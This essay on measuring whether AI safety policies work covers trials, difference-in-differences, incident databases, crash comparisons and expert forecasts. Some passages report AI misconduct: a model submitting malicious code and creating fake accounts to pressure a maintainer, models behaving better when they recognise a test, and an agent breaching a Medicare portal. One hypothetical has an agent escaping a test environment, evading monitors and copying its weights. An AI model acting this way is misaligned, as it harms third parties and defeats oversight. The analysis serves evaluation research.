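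People can also remove a safeguard instead of switching models. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. They found that the filtering worked, but that fine-tuning (further training by a user) might undo it. A trial that tested only the original models would overstate how well the filtering protects against someone able to retrain them.

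Even the corrected figure of 10% covers only success at a laboratory task, and an attack would require more. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* partly accounted for this difference. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, and there is no record of past outbreaks to check it against.

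### Models that recognise tests

These experiments have so far tested whether people and plants change their behaviour. When researchers instead test an AI model's behaviour, the model may recognise the test and behave differently, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to AISI (2026). The attack caused no harm. AISI then replayed the incident in simulations and tested eight models on 100 similar invented scenarios, and it published its investigation in October.

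*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs in those scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how far these models behave better and how far they are better at recognising a test.

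An invented example shows how misleading the measured rate can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and in 1% when it does. If the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new version 90%, the measured rate falls from 18.1% to 2.9%. The new version would be just as dangerous as the old one in situations it didn't take for a test. If a safety law had taken effect between the two versions, an evaluator might credit the law with an 84% reduction in misconduct.

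Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may attack targets it believes are simulated but would leave alone if it thought they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this explained Mythos 5's behavior by adding information to its notes, such as that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they questioned it separately with the same information, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

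Mythos 5's belief that the target was simulated therefore doesn't seem to explain its attack. The result also counts against audits that rely on asking a model what it would do, because a model can answer correctly and still behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has said its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have known it was being tested.

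Evaluators could report results separately for runs in which a model shows signs of recognising the test. But those runs may differ in other ways, such as by having less realistic scenarios, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better design would randomly add or remove clues that a scenario is a test and keep everything else the same. If the model behaves much better when the clues are present, its ordinary test scores are too favourable. Duflo and colleagues kept the repeat measurements in Gujarat unannounced for a similar reason, but unannounced factory visits are much easier to arrange than tests that a capable model can't tell from real work.

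## Comparing incident rates with and without a policy

When evaluators cannot assign a policy at random, they can still compare incident rates with and without it. The simplest way is to count incidents for some period before and after the policy begins. This comparison cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. In AI, a lot changes within a few months, as companies release stronger models, more people use them, and journalists pay more attention to failures.

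Difference-in-differences removes part of this problem by comparing the change in a group that the policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose one state requires safety checks on delivery robots and its neighbour doesn't.

| Injuries a year | Before | After | Change |
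| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State with the rule | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| State without it | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Difference | | | −14 |

A before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of ten injuries prevented by the rule each year. The difference-in-differences estimate is 14, because it assumes that without the rule, injuries in the first state would also have risen by four, to 44.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe what would have happened, and "the same way" can mean more than one thing. If injuries would have grown by the same percentage in both states, the first would have had 48, so the rule prevented 18. The choice of meaning matters most when the groups differ greatly in size.

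Researchers can make the assumption more credible by checking that incident rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the policy, or by trying another comparison group. They can also run a placebo test, in which they pretend the policy began a year earlier and see whether the method finds an effect that can't be real. None of these checks rules out an event that affected only one group just as the policy began. The estimate will also be wrong if the policy affects the comparison group. If companies moved their most dangerous robots to the neighbouring state, injuries would rise there and the rule would seem more effective than it was.

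### Early access to a model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding such flaws and working out how to exploit them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. The 13 were the 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025.

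Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026, then fitted a version of difference-in-differences for many firms and months:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + general level that month + β × access + remainder

N is the number of flaws, and access is 1 for a participating firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The first term accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the second accounts for anything that affected all firms in the same month. β is the estimated effect of access. Because the equation uses a logarithm, it assumes that the two groups would have had equal percentage growth without access. Assuming equal absolute growth would have made no sense, because the participating firms averaged 29 disclosed flaws a month before the launch and the Chinese firms averaged 0.6.

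The estimate of β was 0.784, an increase of about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month. A test suited to so few participating firms gives a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 500 times. Mosk also tried several variations:

| Variation | β | Change in disclosed flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | 0.784 | +119% |
| Poisson model, which uses N itself | 1.136 | +211% |
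| Leaving out Anthropic | 0.862 | +137% |
| Giving participating firms their own trend since January 2024 | 0.687 | +99% |
| Pretending the launch was in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |
| Separate term for the months since Claude Opus 4.6 came out | 0.486 | +63% |
| Comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |

Adding 1 to N before taking the log shrinks the measured growth of small firms. A doubling from one flaw to two counts as 0.41, while a doubling from 100 to 200 counts as 0.69. If every firm had doubled its disclosures, the large American firms would have seemed to grow faster. The Poisson model doesn't have this problem and gives a larger estimate, so the problem can't explain the result. No single firm explains it either, since leaving out each in turn gives estimates between 0.691 and 0.872.

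The row on Claude Opus 4.6 is more troubling because Chinese firms couldn't use that model, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026. The main comparison therefore partly measures access to Anthropic's ordinary models. Estimating the effect of that access separately cuts the effect of Mythos Preview to 63%. That figure may be too low, because many launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April, and the separate estimate includes any effect it had in those weeks.

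The 26 non-Chinese firms make a better comparison in this respect, since they could use the same public models. The estimated effect compared with these firms is only 40% and much less certain. But this comparison has to end in May, because some of the firms may have gained access in June, when Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations. The effect in the comparison with Chinese firms was smaller in the first two months than later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the gap between 40% and 120%.

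Mosk found no sign that the Chinese government had started to hide flaws in Chinese products after the launch, which would have looked like an effect of Glasswing. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by organisations outside the vendors' control barely changed. The check on earlier trends is weaker. The monthly estimates before access ranged from −0.48 to 0.03 and were not statistically significant, but with so few participating firms the check could easily miss a moderate divergence. The placebo test is more reassuring. Access very probably raised the number of disclosed flaws, though perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

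### Whether more disclosed flaws mean less danger

The number of disclosed flaws is a proxy measure, and it could rise whether danger is increasing or decreasing. Finding and fixing a flaw removes a danger that already existed. But once the flaw is published, attackers also know where to look on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

Some evidence suggests the extra disclosures were useful. Flaws found by the average participating firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32, and the most damaging kinds of flaw rose about two and a half times. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were probably not just clearing a backlog. Vendors fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

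Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably, so Mosk concludes that the share fell because defenders disclosed more flaws that attackers weren't exploiting. For example, suppose attackers exploit two of 100 disclosed flaws, and defenders then find and disclose 100 more that no attacker knew about. The share falls from 2% to 1%, but attackers still exploit two flaws.

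That number is too small to show much either way. Flaws exploited within three months of disclosure fell by an estimated 34% relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, but the 95% interval runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Attackers had also prepared many of that period's attacks before the launch. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed, so much of any benefit still depended on how fast people could write and install fixes.

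Glasswing also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. This probably spread some of the benefit to those firms, but it also raised disclosures in the comparison group, so the 40% estimate is likely somewhat too low.

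The study has a larger gap as an evaluation of restricted release, because it doesn't measure what the restriction kept attackers from doing. Attackers had no access to the model whichever firm they attacked, so the comparison shows only how early access affected defenders. Evaluating the restriction would require comparing it with what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, or to nobody. If Anthropic had sold it to everyone, attackers would have had a stronger tool, but the excluded firms could also have used it to fix their own software.

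### Seventeen events and very few incidents

Unlike software flaws, most AI failures have no central public register. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, is among the best-known substitutes. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated the database as epidemiologists treat incomplete disease reports. They corrected for reporting delays, looked for a measure of how much people use each technology, and allowed for media attention. They then assigned each period a phase, such as "rapid expansion". For self-driving vehicles, they had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

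They also compared the average risk score in the six months before and the six months after each of 17 events: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three product launches. With 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one false positive, so they corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, no event had a statistically significant effect. Of the eight events they expected to reduce the score, the score fell after three and rose after four.

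Abraham and colleagues consider this an informative result. They suggest that companies react to accidents so quickly that a six-month window contains both the shock and the recovery. Uber, for example, suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018. This may well be true, but the data could hardly have shown an effect in any case. The database contains about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, and 57% of months have none. At that rate, a standard t-test on two six-month periods would perform roughly as follows, even before the correction for 17 tests:

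| What the policy does | Expected incidents before | Expected incidents after | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.6 | 3.6 | about 5% |
| Halves incidents | 3.6 | 1.8 | about 10% |
| Ends all incidents | 3.6 | 0 | just under 40% |

Even a policy that ended every incident would fail the test more than half the time, so the fact that all 17 events failed it is almost no evidence that they were ineffective.

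The data are also distorted by press coverage, as one of the 17 events shows. Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, and in those reports Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the risk score for self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports, rose because the press wrote so much about Cruise. An evaluator using only that database might have concluded that taking the cars off the road made the road more dangerous. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they always moved together.

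### Deepfakes without a denominator

Abraham and colleagues tested 22 events against 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), using three-month windows. Here a few results remained significant after the correction. The risk score fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and rose by 1.77 after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. The EU AI Act's entry into force in 2024 had no clear effect.

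They attribute the contrast with self-driving cars to who controls the technology. A few companies run the fleets, and a regulator can call them. People have copied deepfake software thousands of times, so nobody can recall it. This plausibly explains why the deepfake score rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data, while the score for self-driving cars returned to its usual level after each crisis.

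The TikTok result deserves much less confidence. In 2020 the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window would contain fewer than one on average. The score measures the gap between recorded incidents and the number a statistical model predicts, so one or two incidents could have changed it substantially. The analysis also lacked a comparison with a platform that kept its old policy.

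The denominator is another weakness. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake tools. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13 incidents a month, the most ever, but the adjusted score fell almost to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger returned to normal. If the number of deepfakes grew more slowly than the number of stars, the same incidents would imply a higher rate.

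### What Waymo's mileage makes possible

Self-driving car companies can count their miles, which makes a much better denominator. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
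| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

At the rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 841 fewer. An observer needs the mileage to account for the fleet's growth, which increases the number of crashes, and the human rate to judge whether 182 is high.

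The human figures come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

The main doubt is that the company chose the outcomes, the baseline and the exclusions itself. For example, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed to them. There is a good reason for this, since police data on human drivers also exclude such crashes. But if driverless cars stop unexpectedly more often than people do and cause others to collide, the comparison would not show that difference. In the company's favour, it takes its crash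 data from federally required reports and publishes a list of the crashes it included, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

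This support is valuable but not fully independent, because both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo filed, and the company lists the institute among its research partners. The estimate also depends on the outside researchers' judgements. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that they started with 736 crashes, judged that 22% were likely to be reportable to the police, and found only 64 that had happened in driverless mode. If the correct count were twice as high, the reduction would be 37% instead of 68%.

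The average also hides large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions that the cars didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that they often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Empty seats probably don't explain most of the difference in injuries, because airbag deployments, which depend less on how many people are in the car, were also lower, by 82%, in Waymo's figures.

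All of these figures compare self-driving cars with human drivers, so they don't measure the effect of a policy. But the same kind of data would suit difference-in-differences well. If every company had to report its crashes and miles in the same form, as IIHS wants, evaluators could compare how crash rates changed after a new rule in states with and without it. Most uses of AI have no denominator like miles driven, although developers could count the tasks their systems carry out.

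### Rules that raise the number of recorded incidents

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

Only the second measures how safe a system is, but a law can also change the third, especially if it creates a duty to report. Suppose companies have 20 incidents a month and disclose 10% of them, so the database records two. If a new law halves the number of incidents to ten but raises the share disclosed to 60%, the database records six, three times as many as before. Difference-in-differences wouldn't help, because only the regulated companies would have to report more.

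A developer's incident record depends on what it publishes. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A developer that disclosed nothing would have a cleaner record in any public database, however its agents behaved. If a law forced that developer to publish its cases, its recorded incidents would rise without any change in its products.

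Comparing incidents by the date they were disclosed can also mislead. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June. In one June case, according to *Information Age*, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The European Commission's new powers began in August. An evaluator who used disclosure dates to compare the months before and after August would count the Medicare breach against those powers, although it happened before they began.

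Governments can reduce this problem by requiring incident reports at least a year before a safety rule takes effect, so that the figures from before and after the rule come from the same reporting system. Evaluators can also estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two independent lists. If a company lists 30 incidents, outside researchers list 20, and 12 are on both lists, the company recorded 60% of those the researchers found. If it also recorded 60% of the rest, there were 50 in total. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to find.

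Reporting bias can also distort studies that link incidents to compliance. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, and used automated searches of the reports to check each one against nine provisions drawn from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use. This figure doesn't measure how often companies broke the law, because the Act didn't exist before 2024 and news reports seldom describe a company's internal monitoring.

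Their most striking result concerns who discovered the incident:

| Who discovered it | Incidents | Coded as at least partly meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders, such as journalists or users | 456 | 5.3% |

The first rate is about 17 times the second. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring plausibly contributes to compliance, but warn that a selection effect could be responsible. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run. Also, when a company finds a problem and quietly fixes it, the case rarely reaches a public database, so the 24 cases that did may come mostly from companies proud enough of their monitoring to publish what it found.

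Part of the association also comes from how incidents were coded. Mumtaz and colleagues considered how an incident was discovered when deciding whether it met the AI Act's monitoring duty, so an incident caught by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. Under the American framework, which covers several duties besides monitoring, the rates were 95.8% and 58.1%, a ratio of only 1.65. That ratio is probably a better guide to the size of the association, although monitoring counts toward the American score too.

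The study can't show whether monitoring prevents harm, because every case in it is a failure. Suppose 1,000 monitored systems have five serious incidents in a year and 1,000 unmonitored ones have 20. The monitored systems would have a quarter of the incident rate, but nobody could calculate either rate from a database of incidents, because it would omit the systems that had none.

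## Models and expert estimates of harm avoided

When there are no incidents to compare, researchers can model how the harm comes about, remove the policy from the model, and calculate the resulting harm. If they know too little to build a model, they can ask experts for an estimate. The credibility of either estimate depends on how well that model or those experts have predicted actual events.

### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

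The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which burns skin and can cause cancer.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a future in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. The model calculated chemical reactions, air movements and the absorption of sunlight together, because each affects the others. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

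In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, simulated ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this.

The result is credible because laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had already confirmed the chemistry. Scientists can also test such a model by running it with actual emissions and comparing the results with measured ozone. Most importantly, chlorine destroys ozone in the same way whether or not a treaty exists, so what scientists learn about this process from the real atmosphere also applies to a simulated world without one.

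The simulation's weakest input is the growth rate of CFC production. Over 75 years, production grows ninefold at 3% a year but only doubles at 1%. The simulation also assumes that nobody responds to the loss of ozone, although the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and other governments would probably have acted once people began to get sunburned within minutes. The 67% is therefore an estimate of the harm from never regulating CFCs, which is larger than the harm the treaty itself prevented. The figure for 2020 is less affected because it assumes fewer decades of inaction.

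Estimates of the harm avoided by AI policy can't rely on fixed relationships like those in ozone chemistry. Trials can measure how much an AI model helps a novice, but attackers and developers change what they do when the rules change, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another.

### The year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion finding and fixing these faults, and estimates of worldwide spending reached $500 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double-billing by credit card companies and problems with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The committee concluded that the effort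 had been justified.

Quiggin (2004, *The Y2K scare*) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K preparation was wasted, because those who did little also came to little harm. Italy's official coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were unprepared, yet few of them reported failures. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, partly because many organisations began their financial year 2000 then. No critical system was reported to have failed that year. Quiggin concludes that organisations could have fixed most systems after they failed and taken precautions only with a few critical ones.

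Tests before the date change are better evidence, because they show what unrepaired systems would have done. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) reports that when Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, and about three of those had faults. Thomas also describes an actual failure at an aluminium plant, where a leap-year fault in a control program shut down the plant and damaged equipment on the 366th day of 1996. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same program, but its staff were warned in time to override it by hand. Although this was not a Y2K fault, it shows that date errors could do real damage and that staff could easily prevent it if warned.

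Other tests support the sceptics. The Senate committee reports that in late 1999 analysts put the failure rate of chips built into equipment at 0.001%. About a year earlier they had projected 2% to 3%, at least 2,000 times as high.

The comparison between countries is less conclusive than it looks. Italy's government supposedly spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* cites Gartner as saying that this covered only the running costs of its coordination effort. The Senate committee also found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had declared no incidents to the official international centre even though reliable news services had reported some.

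Countries that did little about the millennium bug also benefited from other countries' work. Multinational companies repaired their facilities abroad, and late starters could use American tools and experience. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes a similar argument about software fixes that suppliers distributed worldwide. In difference-in-differences terms, these countries were a comparison group that received part of the treatment.

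Quiggin replies that if late starters could borrow from others, Australia should have done so too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but waiting to borrow works only if someone else goes first. Italy's experience suggests that extra spending achieved little once others had developed the tools, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

Thomas and Quiggin had both taken sides before the event. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international consulting on the problem, while Quiggin had publicly doubted its seriousness since 1998. Quiggin also notes in *Y2K* that almost no serious peer-reviewed research assessed the danger or compared possible responses. Repairing important systems that had failed tests very probably prevented some real trouble, and much of the remaining work probably achieved little, but nobody knows how much money went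 to each. Organisations could have learned more by publishing their pre-repair test results and leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have a way to learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors, which are events or faults that remove some of the safeguards against damage to a reactor's core. Analysts estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They then have a rough estimate of risk:

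core-damage rate = sum of the precursors' probabilities ÷ years of reactor operation

Suppose a storm cuts a plant's power supply. Each of its two backup generators has a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail, there is a 20% chance that staff won't restore power in time. If the generators fail independently, the precursor's score is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If a shared fault, such as bad fuel, adds a 1% chance that both fail together, the score rises to one in 400.

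In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. No accident followed, but analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that the plant's faults had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000.

These scores can reveal progress that neither accidents nor a simple count of near misses would show. If 1,000 years of reactor operation produce ten precursors, each with an average one-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the estimated rate is one core-damage accident per 100,000 years of operation. If a new rule leaves the number of precursors at ten but cuts their average chance to one in 10,000, the estimated risk falls by 90%. The estimate depends on the analysts' model of the plant, and it leaves out any route to an accident that they haven't thought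 of.

An AI version would need several things that nuclear regulators already have:

| Nuclear analysis | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One defined outcome, core damage | A specific harm, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control | Catastrophes could take many routes |
| Event reports that plants have to file | A duty to report near misses, including those inside the company | Developers often choose what to disclose |
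| A map of each plant's safeguards | A list of the barriers left after each incident | Some barriers lie outside the company |
| Failure records for pumps and valves | Tested failure rates for monitors and filters | A new model can make old rates useless |
| Years of reactor operation | Tasks that AI agents carry out | Developers hold the figures |

Suppose an agent escapes a test environment and tries to copy its weights to an outside server. Analysts guess that the network monitor misses 10% of such attempts, that staff fail to notice 20% of those, and that an agent that gets this far has a 5% chance of finding enough computing power to run. Multiplying these guesses gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 27,000 to one in 37. An agent that can fool one monitor is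 also more likely to fool the next, so multiplying the guesses as if they were independent would understate the risk.

Even rough scores would improve on the incident databases, which don't measure how close each incident came to disaster. An incident in which the last barrier stopped an agent should count far more than one in which the first barrier did.

### RAND's panel of experts

For most AI policies, nobody has the data for either kind of model, so estimates have to rely on expert judgement. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of law and policy. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see the rest of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The study, done for the research institute RAND, ran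 for three rounds in January and February 2025.

The experts had little confidence that any of the 11 categories would push developers to make a catastrophe less likely. They were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible.

| Most promising | Least promising |
| --- | --- |
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
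| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
| | Government restrictions on particular actors |

They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend measures that don't require federal action, and suggest strengthening them with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

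The ranking doesn't show which measures would reduce risk most if governments adopted them. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk by 30% but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 5% and have a 90% chance of adoption. The expected cuts are 3% and 4.5%, so an expert could reasonably call the voluntary standards more promising. But someone evaluating an audit law that has already passed needs the 30% figure.

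The growing scepticism is also hard to interpret. The participants may have learned from one another's arguments, or they may have moved toward the group's opinion. During the study, President Trump took office and revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI, which may also have affected their views. The panel had only 24 participants, so a different one might have ranked the categories differently.

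### Simulating policies with language models

Panels are slow and can compare only a few options. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used language models to compare thousands of combinations of measures against three possible effects of AI on the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

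One study started with short stories that GPT-4 wrote about harms from AI, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had proposed countermeasures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of these measures were in force. Another model rated the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The study counted the drop in ratings as the harm avoided.

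The 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow about two billion combinations. Barnett and colleagues searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best sets found so far. It scored each set on harm avoided, the four researchers' judgment of its cost, and its public popularity.

| What the search favoured | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity |
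| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoided only | 11 | 1.76 points |
| Harm avoided, cost and popularity equally | 1 | 1.28 points |

A single measure therefore achieved almost three quarters of the reduction that 11 measures did. For political manipulation, that measure required technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data, which seems unlikely to prevent most of the harm. A more likely explanation is that a language model asked to rewrite a story with a policy in force tends to write one in which the policy works.

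Barnett and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of 109 Americans, who judged 18 of the stories. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In an earlier set of ratings, individual people had hardly agreed with one another, so the model predicts the average of widely differing ratings.

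This shows that the model can predict what people think of a story. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and offer the method only as a way to choose options for further study. A stronger test would use laws with known results. For example, researchers could describe New York's law on hiring algorithms to a model that had never read about its results and see whether it predicted that few employers would publish audits.

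### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a prevented catastrophe, but the same kinds of experts also make forecasts that can be checked against events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
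| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
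| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even recent forecasts missed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

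These misses are less independent than they appear in the table, because AI improved faster than most people expected, which was enough to make many forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close, including 40% for FrontierMath against an actual 40.7%, though they were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

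Forecasters did better on AI's effects on society, where most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In the laboratory trial with novices, experts overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks, an error in the opposite direction from the benchmark forecasts. A poor record on benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that experts misjudge policies equally badly, or in which direction they err.

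Most forecasts made in early 2025 underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to distrust estimates that depend on how capable future models will be. RAND's panel gave its answers during that period. If its members also expected weaker models, they may have underestimated the danger without new rules and overestimated how long safeguards designed for 2025 models would keep working.

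### Forecasts conditional on a policy

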